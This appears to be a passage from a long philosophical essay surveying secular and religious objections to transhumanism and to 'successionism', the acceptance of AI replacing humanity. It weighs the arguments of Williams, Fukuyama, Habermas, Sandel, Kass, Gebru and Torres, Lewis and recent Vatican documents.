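Bernard Williams had already defended a preference for human beings in "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. He denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans could be more or less important than anything else. In his view, people matter to one another and need no further justification for caring about that. He also rejected the comparison between this preference and racism. Racists, he argued, usually feel obliged to invent another reason, such as a claim that their victims are stupid, whereas people readily accept "she's a human being" as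 a reason to help someone.

Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that the world would be better if they took charge of it or removed us. He thought it would be fair to ask a human being who agreed with them, "Which side are you on?"

This directly challenges Sutton, who asked Patel to step aside from being human and "take the point of view of the universe". Sutton also told Price that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. He said he could accept human extinction if humans really were preventing the universe from being as good as it could be. Williams would ask who is supposed to make that judgement.

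Successionists can answer that people in many unjust wars have asked which side someone was on, and that loyalty often made them do terrible things. They are right that loyalty has limits. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not enslave the neighbours' children. Williams's argument is a good defence of people who refuse to step aside, but it would not excuse cruelty to a conscious machine.

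Samuel similarly argues that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. A conscious machine would also be someone, so her argument can't show that its life would be worthless. But the argument does give people a reason not to regard their own disappearance as a fair exchange.

### The public dispute

Samuel's article described the New York symposium for a general audience in May 2026. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. One researcher at a major AI company told her that he could accept human extinction because AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on in them. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and expected only a select group to make it through. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where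 most people disagreed with him.

Samuel doesn't think humanity should try to stay exactly as it is. She thinks Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human" is not enough of a guide, because humans have always changed. She wants a new humanism for deciding which changes are worth making.

On 1 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the company wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", rather than entities that would replace them. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an article for The Nation, Émile Torres (2026) contrasts this with Altman's earlier statements. In 2017, Altman wrote that humans could either be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a successful way to merge with it.

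The two statements conflict less than Torres suggests. Altman offered merging as a way to avoid being replaced, and a promise to "augment" people is compatible with merging. But his promise is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a company could build such systems, call them tools and still leave most people with no work to do.

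Torres also claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley, from the most worried to the most enthusiastic, expects a digital future in which the age of biological humans ends. This claim groups people who want to upload their minds with people who don't care whether humans survive. It also covers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Kulveit tries to explain why successionism spreads, leaving aside whether it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may feel sad that machines will make human achievements look small, and they would like to be on the winning side. Successionism relieves all this discomfort, because believing it lets them see themselves as heroes and the future as good.

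This probably describes some people. But one comment on Kulveit's essay points out that a critic could explain away the fear of AI the same way, by saying that people enjoy possessing a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that successionism has "close to zero" support among philosophers, and that those who examine its arguments find clear mistakes. Shiller shows that support isn't quite zero, and critics still have to demonstrate each mistake. Opponents have a comforting motive too, since most people would like to believe that nobody could replace them.

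It is hard to say how many people are successionists. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that the number was small but that the believers held positions of great influence, an impression he had formed at conferences and dinners. Neither Kulveit nor Torres cites a survey, and the guest list of an invitation-only symposium can't replace one. A useful survey would have to ask separately whether succession is inevitable, whether it is permissible and whether it is good, because Patel, for instance, would answer yes to the first question and might well answer no to the others.

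## Secular objections: human nature, equality and power

Many people who oppose letting machines take control of the future also object to enhancing human beings. Philosophers made most of the early secular objections, from the late 1990s onwards, asking how enhancement would affect human nature, equality and the way people see themselves. More recent critics have asked who pays for the technology, who profits from it and where the ideas came from.

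### Fukuyama's Factor X

In 2004, the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight intellectuals which idea would most threaten human welfare if people embraced it. Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism, as Bostrom recounts in a reply from that year. In *Transhumanism*, Fukuyama (2004) argued that equality might be the first thing transhumanism destroys. The Declaration of Independence proclaimed all men equal, but its signatories left out women and black people, and advanced societies only slowly accepted that being human entitles a person to equal rights. Fukuyama thinks this equality rests on the belief that people share a human essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence, and he asks what rights the improved people would claim over those left behind.

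In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama had called this essence Factor X, meaning whatever remains of a person stripped of every accidental characteristic. He locates it in the way reason, language, moral choice and emotion come together in a whole human being, rather than in any one of them alone, and he ties it to the genes typical of our species.

This definition makes it hard to say which changes would destroy Factor X. A woman with twice the normal memory would still reason, speak, love and make moral choices. A drug that took away everyone's capacity for guilt would be much more likely to destroy it, but it would be strange to call that drug an enhancement. Bostrom also pointed out that Fukuyama needs to assume both that a single human essence exists and that only beings who have it deserve equal rights.

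The philosopher Allen Buchanan gave a fuller answer in a 2009 article and in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He defends the kind of threshold for moral status that Bostrom's account of posthuman dignity needs. In his view, everyone who can reason about what to do and be accountable to others for their conduct meets the threshold and has equal moral status.

A critic can ask why there should be only one threshold of moral status. Most people think a human being counts for more than a mouse, largely because of a difference in mental capacity, so a being with a far greater mind might stand above us in the same way. Buchanan answers that nobody has described a capacity that would give anyone this higher status. The philosopher Nicholas Agar replied in 2013 that we shouldn't expect to be able to describe one, since a mouse couldn't describe the capacity that gives us ours. He took the possibility seriously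 enough to argue against creating such beings, because they might be entitled to sacrifice us for their own benefit. Agar is right that a higher status could exist even if we can't imagine it, but our failure to imagine it is no reason to believe it does.

Buchanan himself raises a more practical danger. Courts can take away an adult's right to manage her own affairs if they judge her incompetent, and competence depends partly on how complicated life is. If most people became far more intelligent and rearranged law, finance and medicine to suit themselves, they might conclude that ordinary people could no longer cope and needed guardians. Ordinary people would then lose much of their freedom, even though they kept their moral status.

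This political danger is the part of Fukuyama's argument that holds up. Sharing a human essence with the people they enslaved didn't restrain slave owners, so a common nature has never been much protection without laws. But people have used imaginary differences in ability to excuse domination, so it is reasonable to worry about what they would do if the differences were real.

Fukuyama also makes an argument that doesn't concern rights, which is that our good traits are closely connected to our bad ones. He says that without aggression we couldn't defend ourselves, and without jealousy we would never feel love. Changing one trait would therefore change others, with results nobody can foresee. This is a good reason to proceed slowly, and it resembles Bostrom and Sandberg's advice to ask why evolution has not already made a change. It is less convincing as a reason never to start, because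 people already differ widely in these traits, and some who are hardly jealous still love their families.

### Who would get it first

Enhancement could also worsen existing inequalities. Fukuyama expects biotechnology's benefits to be out of reach for people in the poorest countries, and asks whether anyone in a rich country could realistically refuse enhancement once others had moved ahead. The environmental writer Bill McKibben developed this second worry in *Enough* (2003). Parents who bought the best genes available for a child would find a few years later that other parents could buy better ones. He compares the older child to an outdated version of Windows. In this scenario, younger enhanced children, rather than machines, make people obsolete.

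Bostrom and Ord's answer to Holm applies here too, since intelligence is useful for more than getting ahead. But jobs and university places do go to whoever is ahead, and parents who don't want to compete might feel forced to. McKibben's comparison is most accurate for changes made before birth, because a child's inherited genes would be much harder to update than an adult's drug or implant.

The price of one recent gene therapy gives some support to the worry about poor countries. In December 2023, American regulators approved the first treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a therapy for sickle-cell disease, and its makers set a list price of $2.2 million per patient. Most people with the disease live in Africa. Governments would have less reason to subsidise an enhancement than this cure for a serious illness, so enhancements might be even harder for poor people to get.

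Buchanan is more optimistic. He argues that some enhancements would make people more productive, which would give governments a reason to spread them, as they spread literacy and vaccination. New technologies also tend to become cheaper. Mobile phones, for example, went from a luxury to an ordinary possession within a few decades. But early owners couldn't use their phones to prevent others from getting them, whereas a small group with much greater intelligence might gain enough wealth and influence to protect its lead.

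Inequality is a strong reason to care about how enhancement is introduced. Governments could subsidise it, as they do schooling, or delay it until it is cheap. Inequality is a weaker reason to forbid enhancement, because most valuable medicines reached the rich first and few people think doctors should have withheld them from everyone.

In 2002, the health lawyer George Annas, with Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, proposed an international treaty to ban human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They warned of conflict between humans and posthumans. They also argued that such changes affect the whole species, so no scientist, company or country has the authority to make them alone. They wanted the burden of proof to fall on anyone who proposed such a change.

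Their point about authority, though appealing, would also cover many things nobody considers a crime. Farming, for example, changed the human species without worldwide consent when adults in some populations evolved the ability to digest milk. Annas and his colleagues can answer that scientists would be acting deliberately and much faster. This difference supports strict public oversight of inheritable changes, particularly while doctors can't predict their effects. A permanent ban would need a further argument, because once a change proved safe, requiring worldwide consent would let a few governments deny it to everybody.

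### Habermas on children whom somebody designed

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas would object to parents choosing their children's genes even if every family had the same opportunity to do so. In an argument published in 2001, which appeared in English as *The Future of Human Nature*, he says people can be responsible moral agents only if they regard themselves as authors of their own lives and as the equals of everyone else. Until now, chance has decided which genes each person starts with. Parents who chose them would become, in a phrase quoted in *Medicine as Culture Illness* (2025), "co-authors of the life of another". The child might then find it hard to accept sole responsibility for how she lived.

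Parents already influence their children enormously by bringing them up. Habermas replies that a child can dispute her upbringing and eventually reject it, which she can't do with her genes. The relationship is also unequal in a way that ordinary parenthood isn't, because the child can never exchange places with the person who designed her. He further suggests that genetic intervention could weaken the shared understanding of what a human being is, which he thinks morality depends on.

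Habermas exaggerates how much control the designers would have. He writes of "genetic programming", but as Metapsychology's review of *The Future of Human Nature* objects, the genome is not a program. It is one of many developmental resources and shapes a person only in combination with the others. Parents who chose genes associated with musical ability might still have a daughter who preferred football.

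The remaining question is whether the parents' intention matters. Suppose two girls have the same genes for a good memory, one by chance and the other because her parents chose them. They have the same abilities and the same lives open to them. Neither consented to her genes, and neither could have. So the girl whose genes were chosen isn't less free, though she may feel less free because she knows what her parents wanted.

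That feeling could matter a lot, especially if the parents wanted something specific. A boy whose parents selected him to be a cellist might resent every lesson. But he might feel much the same if they had made him start the cello at three, and some effects of early upbringing, such as a person's first language, are about as hard to undo as a gene. Habermas's argument therefore counts against parents who try to settle what a child will do with her life, but it applies much less to choosing a trait that would help in almost any life. He accepts genetic treatment of serious diseases because parents can safely assume that the child would agree to it, and they could arguably assume the same about resistance to infection.

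His claim about how such children would feel is also a prediction that nobody can yet check. The twins whose genes He Jiankui edited are still young children, and he was trying to protect them from a virus rather than to influence their choice of career.

### Sandel and the sense of a gift

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, thinks Habermas has misidentified the problem. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2004), an Atlantic essay he later expanded into a book, Sandel says that people struggle to explain their unease about becoming "better than well". He traces the unease to a drive to master nature, including human nature. That drive, he argues, leaves no room for seeing our talents as gifts that we didn't earn and don't fully control.

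Sandel denies that the argument is disguised religion, though it can sound that way because a gift usually has a giver. Commonweal explains that even strict secularists speak of an athlete's gifts, and they may mean only that some talents are beyond anyone's control.

Sandel expects three attitudes to change if people lose this sense. Parents would become less humble, because a child they designed couldn't surprise them as children do now. Responsibility would become crushing, and a basketball coach who now blames a player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Solidarity would weaken, since successful people would see their talents as their own achievement and feel they owed nothing to those with less.

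Crooked Timber's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) offers some evidence for the point about responsibility, using the example of Down's syndrome. In most rich countries where abortion is legal, having a child with the condition is now usually a choice, even if the choice was only to decline a test. The review suggests that people may come to hold someone responsible for other people's talents or lack of talent. A mother who declined testing might then get less sympathy when she asked for help.

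The link from responsibility to solidarity is weaker. Sandel compares society to an insurance scheme, in which healthy people share the costs of illness because they don't know who will become ill. If people knew their genetic prospects, those with good ones would want to leave. But that danger comes from genetic knowledge, which people can get from an ordinary test without enhancing anyone. Governments can also stop people from leaving by requiring everyone to contribute, as many national health systems do.

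The philosopher Frances Kamm published the most thorough reply to Sandel in *Is There a Problem with Enhancement?* (2005). She points out that a person can want a good result without wanting mastery for its own sake. A father who gives his daughter a better memory may simply want her to enjoy learning. Even if he did want control, that would be a flaw in him and might not make the act wrong, just as a vain surgeon may still be right to operate. Kamm also observes that illness is as natural as talent. Since Sandel wants doctors to treat disease, he already accepts a good deal of mastery over nature and needs some other reason to object to enhancement.

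Sandel thinks parents should accept children as they come. Kamm answers that before a child exists, there is nobody to accept or reject. People looking for a spouse may have certain qualities in mind, then love the particular person they find, even when those qualities fade. Parents could likewise hope for certain traits beforehand and love whatever child they had.

This reply works for most parents, but it is too optimistic about those who have paid a large sum for a particular result. Kamm worries that most people have a limited idea of what is good, so if they designed their children they might keep choosing the same few admired traits. Chance produces people with qualities nobody would have thought to choose. Her worry preserves much of what is attractive in Sandel's essay without requiring anyone to regard nature as a benefactor.

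### Kass on disgust and effort

Leon Kass, who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, opposed human cloning in his essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997). He argued that disgust can express a wisdom that people are unable to put into words. Few people can give a complete argument against incest or eating human flesh, but someone who felt no horror at them until he heard such an argument would seem to be missing something.

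Kass admitted that disgust is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. This admission seriously weakens his appeal to disgust. Many white Americans were once disgusted by marriage between black and white people, and their disgust contained no wisdom. People can tell good disgust from bad only by looking for a harm or wrong that might explain it. In most cases of incest they can find one, such as the abuse of a child's trust. Disgust at an enhancement is therefore a reason to look for a problem, but it loses its authority if a careful search finds none.

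The Council's report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) gives one such reason. Its members worried that achievements made with the help of drugs would no longer be fully a person's own. An athlete who trains improves through her own activity and can understand how her effort led to the result, whereas a drug changes her body without any activity on her part. The Council thought this worry went beyond cheating, because it would remain even if every competitor took the drug.

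The contrast is less sharp in practice. Steroids help athletes recover faster and train harder, so those who take them may put in more effort than their rivals. A student who takes a drug to concentrate still has to read the book. The Council's point is strongest where effort is the purpose of the activity. Someone who takes a helicopter to a summit has not climbed the mountain, and a man who needed a pill to feel affection for his friends might wonder whether he liked them.

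In much of life, though, people mainly want the result. A patient would be glad if her surgeon took a safe drug that steadied his hands, and wouldn't care whether the steadiness was his own achievement. If a drug helped a biologist cure malaria, it would be perverse to wish that she had worked without it and failed. The Council's argument gives people a reason to keep some activities free of enhancement, as sports authorities already do.

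### Agar's middle position

Agar defended parents' freedom to enhance their children in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004). He still thinks moderate enhancement can be good, but in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he argues against radical enhancement, by which he means raising important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He names Bostrom, Kurzweil and de Grey among its supporters.

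Agar's argument depends on the idea that some things are valuable to beings of a certain kind. Human beings have reason to value human friendships, human sport and the stages of a human life, even if a different species would have none. People enjoy the excitement of watching a sprinter, even though any car could overtake him, because they have legs too and can imagine running as he does. They still play chess against one another, although computers have long been much better at it. A radically enhanced person would lose this connection with ordinary human activities, including the ones she loved before the change.

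Agar can grant that posthuman lives might be excellent for posthumans while denying that this gives a human being a reason to become one. He defends only a reasonable attachment to roughly our present abilities, so he avoids the challenge of Bostrom and Ord's Reversal Test, as does someone who accepts G. A. Cohen's conservatism about value.

Bostrom's comparison with growing up is the natural reply, though it is more convincing about teenagers than about infants, because teenagers already have values of their own. It would be a mistake for a fourteen-year-old to refuse to grow up for fear of losing interest in her favourite band, since she will come to care about other things and will probably be right to do so.

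Agar's view also makes it hard to draw a line between moderate and radical enhancement, because a series of moderate enhancements could add up to a radical one, and each generation might feel attached to the level it had inherited. He could accept this, because nobody in the series would have to give up what mattered to her. His argument would then apply more to how fast any one person should change than to what humanity may eventually become. It is sensible advice for an individual, particularly when the change is irreversible, but it doesn't show that someone less attached to ordinary human life would be wrong to leave it.

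### The eugenics charge

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the attempt to improve the human species through selective breeding. Thomas notes that Galton's followers in Britain included John Maynard Keynes and William Beveridge, and that governments in the United States, Canada, Sweden and several other countries set up eugenic programmes. California alone sterilised more than 20,000 people whom officials considered "feeble-minded", and it didn't repeal its sterilisation law until 1979. The Nazis used eugenic ideas to justify mass murder.

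Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, belongs to this history. According to a digest of research by the non-profit organisation Globaia, he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, after he had published his essay on transhumanism. In 1962, he told a symposium that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that the population's inherited qualities were getting worse. He was not a Nazi sympathiser, and in *We Europeans* (1935) he and the anthropologist A. C. Haddon had attacked the racial theories the Nazis relied on. But he still believed in eugenics long after the war had shown what governments could do with it.

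Some scholars see a close connection between transhumanism and eugenics. Thomas quotes the philosopher Susan Levin, who calls Anglo-American eugenics transhumanism's "closest antecedent". Transhumanists usually reply that the old eugenicists relied on the state, while they want individuals to choose. They call the right to modify one's body, or to refuse to, morphological freedom.

The reply answers the worst part of the charge, because forced sterilisation and murder were wrong whatever their supposed benefits. But the eugenicists also ranked people's worth by their inherited traits, and private choices can express such a ranking too. Wanting better memory doesn't require contempt for forgetful people, any more than wanting glasses requires contempt for the short-sighted. The duty Savulescu proposes, to select the child likely to have the best life, is more open to the charge, since parents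 must rank possible lives to follow it, and many disabled people say that outsiders rank their lives too low.

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Émile Torres extended the charge to AI in a 2024 paper, using an acronym they had invented, TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon, and cosmists share many of the extropians' hopes for space and new kinds of mind. Rationalists try to improve the way people reason, effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are rooted in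 twentieth-century eugenics, and that racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among the people pursuing it.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) outlines how Gebru and Torres support this. They describe a first wave of eugenics that began with Galton and a second that began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within one generation. They say that the seven movements share members and a history, and that their adherents imagine the future as either paradise or doom. They also point to these circles' emphasis on IQ and support for Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence. Billionaires have given the movements tens of billions of dollars.

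*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records the stronger criticism that these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres, argues that the utopia is promised as liberation for all of humanity but rests on an idea of "Man" that leaves out Black people.

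An idea's origins can't show that it is false. Galton also helped invent correlation and regression, which researchers now use to study racial discrimination. Huxley's support for eugenics doesn't settle whether a longer life would be good, and Galton's beliefs have no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would obey its makers. Critics can use an idea's origins to decide where to look for surviving prejudices. Gebru and Torres say they have found some in quotations from prominent figures. If so, the quotations are evidence against the people quoted, but it would take a survey or a study of decisions to show how common such attitudes are among the thousands of people who work on AI.

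Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers can test a program that translates Danish because they know what it is for, but they can't design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore consider such a system inherently unsafe and want researchers to build tools with definite purposes. They add that companies can use talk of future catastrophe to avoid responsibility for present harms to workers and users. Someone could accept both points without taking a view on transhumanism.

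In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that the label turns separate beliefs into one ideology. Gebru and Torres apply it to both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay causes deaths. Brennan grants that the two men share assumptions that outsiders may miss, for example that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. American Republicans and Democrats likewise share a belief in elections, but that doesn't tell anyone how a person will vote. Similarly, an effective altruist may worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

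Brennan also thinks that much of the quarrel is about facts. Anyone who believed that AI might kill everybody within 30 years would consider it urgent, whether or not she cared about people in the distant future. This is right, and it weakens the claim that such fears must come from a strange philosophy. But it only partly answers Gebru and Torres's claim that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though many of the people involved don't hold them. Testing that claim would require knowing whether companies would behave differently without these beliefs, and the prospect of enormous profits might be enough to keep them going.

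### Transhumanism and capitalism

Thomas's objection centres on profit. He argues that human enhancement would arrive under advanced capitalism, where companies develop technologies to sell them and to get more out of workers and customers. Transhumanists, he says, overlook this social setting and treat technology as a neutral tool. Max More and Natasha Vita-More say that transhumanists need inclusivity, plurality and a willingness to keep questioning what they know. Thomas doubts that any of these could survive, because he thinks transhumanists and capitalists both treat everything, including people, as a means to be made more efficient.

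Enhancement could threaten plurality even if no official forces anyone to accept it. Morphological freedom gives an office worker the right to refuse an implant that improves concentration. But if most of her colleagues accept one and her employer raises its targets, she may have to choose between the implant and her job. If she and the other holdouts choose to keep their jobs, everyone in the office ends up with the same modification.

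Thomas also describes how rich donors changed the movement, citing the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist. Hughes says that by 2009 libertarians supported by organisations backed by the investor Peter Thiel had replaced progressives in the leadership of Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association. He argues for a more egalitarian transhumanism and says polls suggested that most of the association's members agreed with him. If he is right, the views of leaders and donors are a poor guide to those of ordinary transhumanists, though donors have more say over which technologies get built.

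J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who sketched many of transhumanism's hopes in the 1920s, were socialists who saw science as a weapon against the old social order, so it is hard to claim that transhumanism needs capitalism. Thomas's objection therefore applies mainly to enhancement under present conditions. It supports strong labour laws and public control of the technology, but it would have much less force against a health service that offered everyone a safe treatment against ageing. Thomas could reply that governments in capitalist countries also want productive workers. They do, but they have also paid for the care of people who will never work again.

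### Whether the promises are believable

The science journalist Adam Becker attacks the forecasts themselves in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He regards superintelligent AI as a fantasy and denies that people will settle other planets. He says a person would have a better chance of surviving on Earth, even after an asteroid strike like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, than in a Martian base that depended on supplies from Earth. He also argues that humanity's greatest problems are social, so more energy or "intelligence" is unlikely to solve them.

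The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered Becker in a very hostile review, *The penalty of Adams* (2026). He thinks the older resistance of Kass and Fukuyama is mostly over and that Becker represents a new kind of opponent. He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence impossible while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it.

The accusation is fair if Becker fears superintelligence itself. But an attempt to do something impossible can still harm people. A government might sensibly stop a company from draining a lake to power a perpetual motion machine, and Gebru and Torres object to the pursuit of AGI partly because of the electricity and other resources it consumes. Such critics only have to make clear that they want to regulate the attempt.

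Ćirković is more persuasive about Mars. Any settlement would depend on Earth at first, but that doesn't show it always would. He also rejects the division between social and technological problems, citing the novelist Ursula Le Guin, who described technology as the way people deal with the material world. Vaccines and contraception did change society, so Becker separates the two kinds of problem too sharply. Still, someone has to distribute a new vaccine, and Becker can reply that the obstacle is often people's unwillingness to share what they already have.

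In the same review, Ćirković discusses *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) by the critic Adam Kirsch, who fears that transhumanists would leave a world without us. Ćirković replies that new forms of life don't have to eliminate older ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells evolved, and birds diversified alongside mammals. These examples show that progress doesn't automatically lead to replacement, but they are less reassuring about close competitors. The Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, leaving only some of their genes behind. Enhanced people would compete with us for the same land, jobs and political offices, far more directly than birds compete with mammals.

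Ćirković also makes the mistake of judging claims by their origins, though he doesn't discuss eugenics. He attributes Becker's call for regulation and higher taxes to socialist ideology, and he mentions that a billionaire's foundation gave Becker a grant. Becker's politics and funding don't affect whether a colony on Mars could grow its own food.

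## Religious objections and religious transhumanism

Long before Habermas worried about designed children, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis asked who would hold power if people learned to redesign human nature. He answered in three lectures in Newcastle in February 1943, which he published as *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis said he was not arguing for the existence of God, and he took his examples of moral wisdom from Confucius, ancient Egypt and Hindu law as well as the Bible.

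### Lewis on power over human nature

Lewis argues that what people call man's power over nature is really a power that some people hold over others, with nature as the tool. His examples are aeroplanes, radio and contraceptives. A passenger who buys a plane ticket has not become more powerful himself. The owners can refuse to carry him, and in wartime somebody may use the same invention to bomb him. With contraceptives, the living decide whether future people will exist at all.

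He then argues that if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, through eugenics and a perfect psychology, those descendants would be weaker than their makers. They might inherit marvellous machines, but their makers would already have decided how the descendants would want to use them. Even within the ruling generation, a few hundred planners would decide for billions of people.

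Parents and teachers have always tried to mould children, but Lewis says that in the past they passed on moral standards they believed also applied to themselves. He calls these standards the *Tao*, a Chinese word he uses for the basic morality that he thinks all civilisations share. His planners, the "Conditioners", see morality as one more natural process to control. They can decide whether future people will have a sense of duty, but duty can't guide that decision because it is what they are deciding about. Once they have explained away every moral reason, they can act only on their impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Humanity, having conquered nature, would then be ruled by the natural impulses of a few people.

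The first step is correct, and nobody needs a religion to accept it. Anyone who says that "humanity" will take control of its own evolution should have to specify which people will.

The second step holds only if the planners' work is permanent. Children cleverer than their makers might be harder to control, and they could use later technology to undo what they disliked. Lewis's argument requires planners whom nobody can ever overrule, which is close to Bostrom's fear of a bad singleton that uses mind control to stay in power.

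The last step of Lewis's argument is the least convincing. A mother who learns that her love for her children evolved doesn't stop loving them, and planners who understood where their kindness came from might still be kind. Lewis admits this but says it would be a matter of luck. He also accepts that people can improve traditional morality from within by appealing to its deeper principles. A scientist who wants to protect people from disease can do that, since care for the sick is as traditional as any principle on Lewis's list. His argument therefore applies to people who think they stand outside all morality, and few transhumanists do. Bostrom, for example, defends enhancement by appealing to things people already value, such as health and understanding.

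### The image of God and the body

According to Genesis, God created human beings in his own image. Jews and Christians have long disagreed about what the image consists of. Some identify it with reason, some with the task of looking after the world on God's behalf, and some with the capacity for relationships. If it were reason alone, a machine that reasoned better than people might seem to have more of it, and a person with a severe intellectual disability might seem to have less.

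*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial intelligence that Pope Francis approved, combines all three answers. It quotes Augustine, who located the image of God in reason, but treats reason as belonging to the whole person, including the body, because body and soul form a single nature. On this view, people learn through their senses, emotions and friendships, while a machine only performs tasks, and this would remain true even of a future system that seemed truly intelligent.

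This gives Catholics an answer to successionism, since a machine that outperformed people at every task would still lack what gives people their worth. It doesn't protect them from losing a job or an election to such a machine. It also leaves open whether a machine could have experiences, because the officials infer what machines lack from a theory of human nature rather than from any study of machines.

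The Vatican also accuses transhumanists and posthumanists of seeing the body mainly as an obstacle. The International Theological Commission compares them to the Gnostics, members of ancient religious movements who hoped to escape the material world. The comparison fits people who want to upload their minds, but hardly fits Aubrey de Grey, who wants to keep people's existing bodies healthy for centuries.

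The Commission makes a better point about the "cult of the body" in rich countries. People who pursue an ideal body through surgery and drugs often dislike the one they have, even though they may seem to love the body. This could be as true of someone who has never heard of transhumanism as of someone who wants to live to 300.

### Limits, love and solidarity

In *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, the International Theological Commission describes four ways people can face being finite. They can treat the finite world as if it were everything, flee into a false infinity, or try to come to terms with their limits. They can also live with the tension between being finite and longing for something infinite, in the hope of a fulfilment that comes as a gift.

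The Commission recommends living with the tension. It would say that a transhumanist who hopes to exist forever inside a computer is fleeing into a false infinity. But it rejects resignation, so it would not side with the wise men in Bostrom's fable who tell people to accept the dragon. Its recommendation depends on there being a God who can satisfy the longing. Someone who shares the longing but doubts that anything will satisfy it might reasonably prefer to accept her limits.

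Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, gives the fullest account of why limits could be valuable. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers, and released it ten days later. He objects to the idea that a human being is something to perfect or surpass, not to technology itself. He argues that people who see humans this way will find it easier to regard some lives as less useful, and may then ask the weakest to make "necessary sacrifices" for the good of the species.

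Leo thinks that people often flourish through their limitations. When someone is ill or bereaved, others can learn compassion, and the sufferer may discover how close other people can be. People who have felt weak can more easily see that dignity doesn't depend on strength. He even says that eliminating suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire, since anyone who loves will sometimes suffer.

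The Commission adds a political version of this argument. Hospitals and schools exist because people have needs in common. If a small group no longer fell ill or grew old, its members would seem to have little reason to keep supporting institutions they didn't use. Sandel has a similar worry about solidarity, but the Commission's argument doesn't depend on seeing talents as gifts.

People can't tell from Leo's argument which limits they should keep. A cancer ward may be full of compassion, but that is no reason to preserve cancer, and Leo himself says it is right to relieve suffering. Bostrom and Ord's Reversal Test also poses a problem for his argument, since few people would want more illness in the hope of more love.

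Christian belief raises a further difficulty for the argument that love depends on human limits. Christians expect the resurrected to love perfectly without sickness or death, so ageing and death can't be necessary for love. A Catholic can answer that the saints in heaven are still limited in the way that matters, because they depend on God and on one another. This is a good answer, but a person who stayed healthy for three centuries would also depend on others for company, food and affection. The argument therefore works much less well against people who want a longer life than against those who hope to need nobody.

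The Commission also says that a disability can be part of who someone is and an opportunity for wisdom, but it denies that God directly wills congenital disabilities. Readers could misuse this to tell disabled people that they should be grateful. But the Commission recognizes that a person may not experience her condition as a defect at all, which advocates of enhancement can miss. A deaf woman who refuses a hearing implant and another who wants one can both be right about their own lives.

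### What Leo says about work

Leo treats work as part of human dignity as well as a source of income. Through work, people develop their abilities, support their families and build together what none of them could build alone. For believers, work also continues God's creation. He therefore thinks that financial aid may be necessary in an emergency but can't be the only response to poverty, and he fears that a rich society with jobs for only a few would force everyone else into inactivity. He wants companies that automate to protect and retrain workers through measures that others can verify.

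This fits awkwardly with his claim that people's worth doesn't depend on their usefulness. Leo can say that work expresses a dignity people already have, so a retired nun or a man too disabled to work has lost none of it. But if people need activity, responsibility and company, they might find these in raising children or running a choir. His argument supports giving everybody something worthwhile to do, which may not have to be a paid job.

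### Becoming more than human

Leo says that Christians have for centuries hoped to become "more than human" through grace, meaning God's free gift of himself. Following Thomas Aquinas, he holds that nothing God has created can bring about this change. The distance between human beings and God is infinite, so a longer life or a higher IQ brings nobody any closer. Grace makes people more loving and so more fully human. Leo adds that engineers treat an error in an algorithm as a flaw to remove, but a person's error can be the start of a profound change.

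The Commission uses the older word "deification", or *theosis* in Greek, and calls it the exact opposite of transhumanists' attempt to make themselves gods. It quotes the fourth-century bishop Athanasius, who wrote that the Son of God became human "to make us God". It also cites Dante, who in the *Paradiso* used the verb *trasumanar* (to pass beyond the human) about 600 years before Huxley wrote of transhumanism. Dante thought words could not describe the experience.

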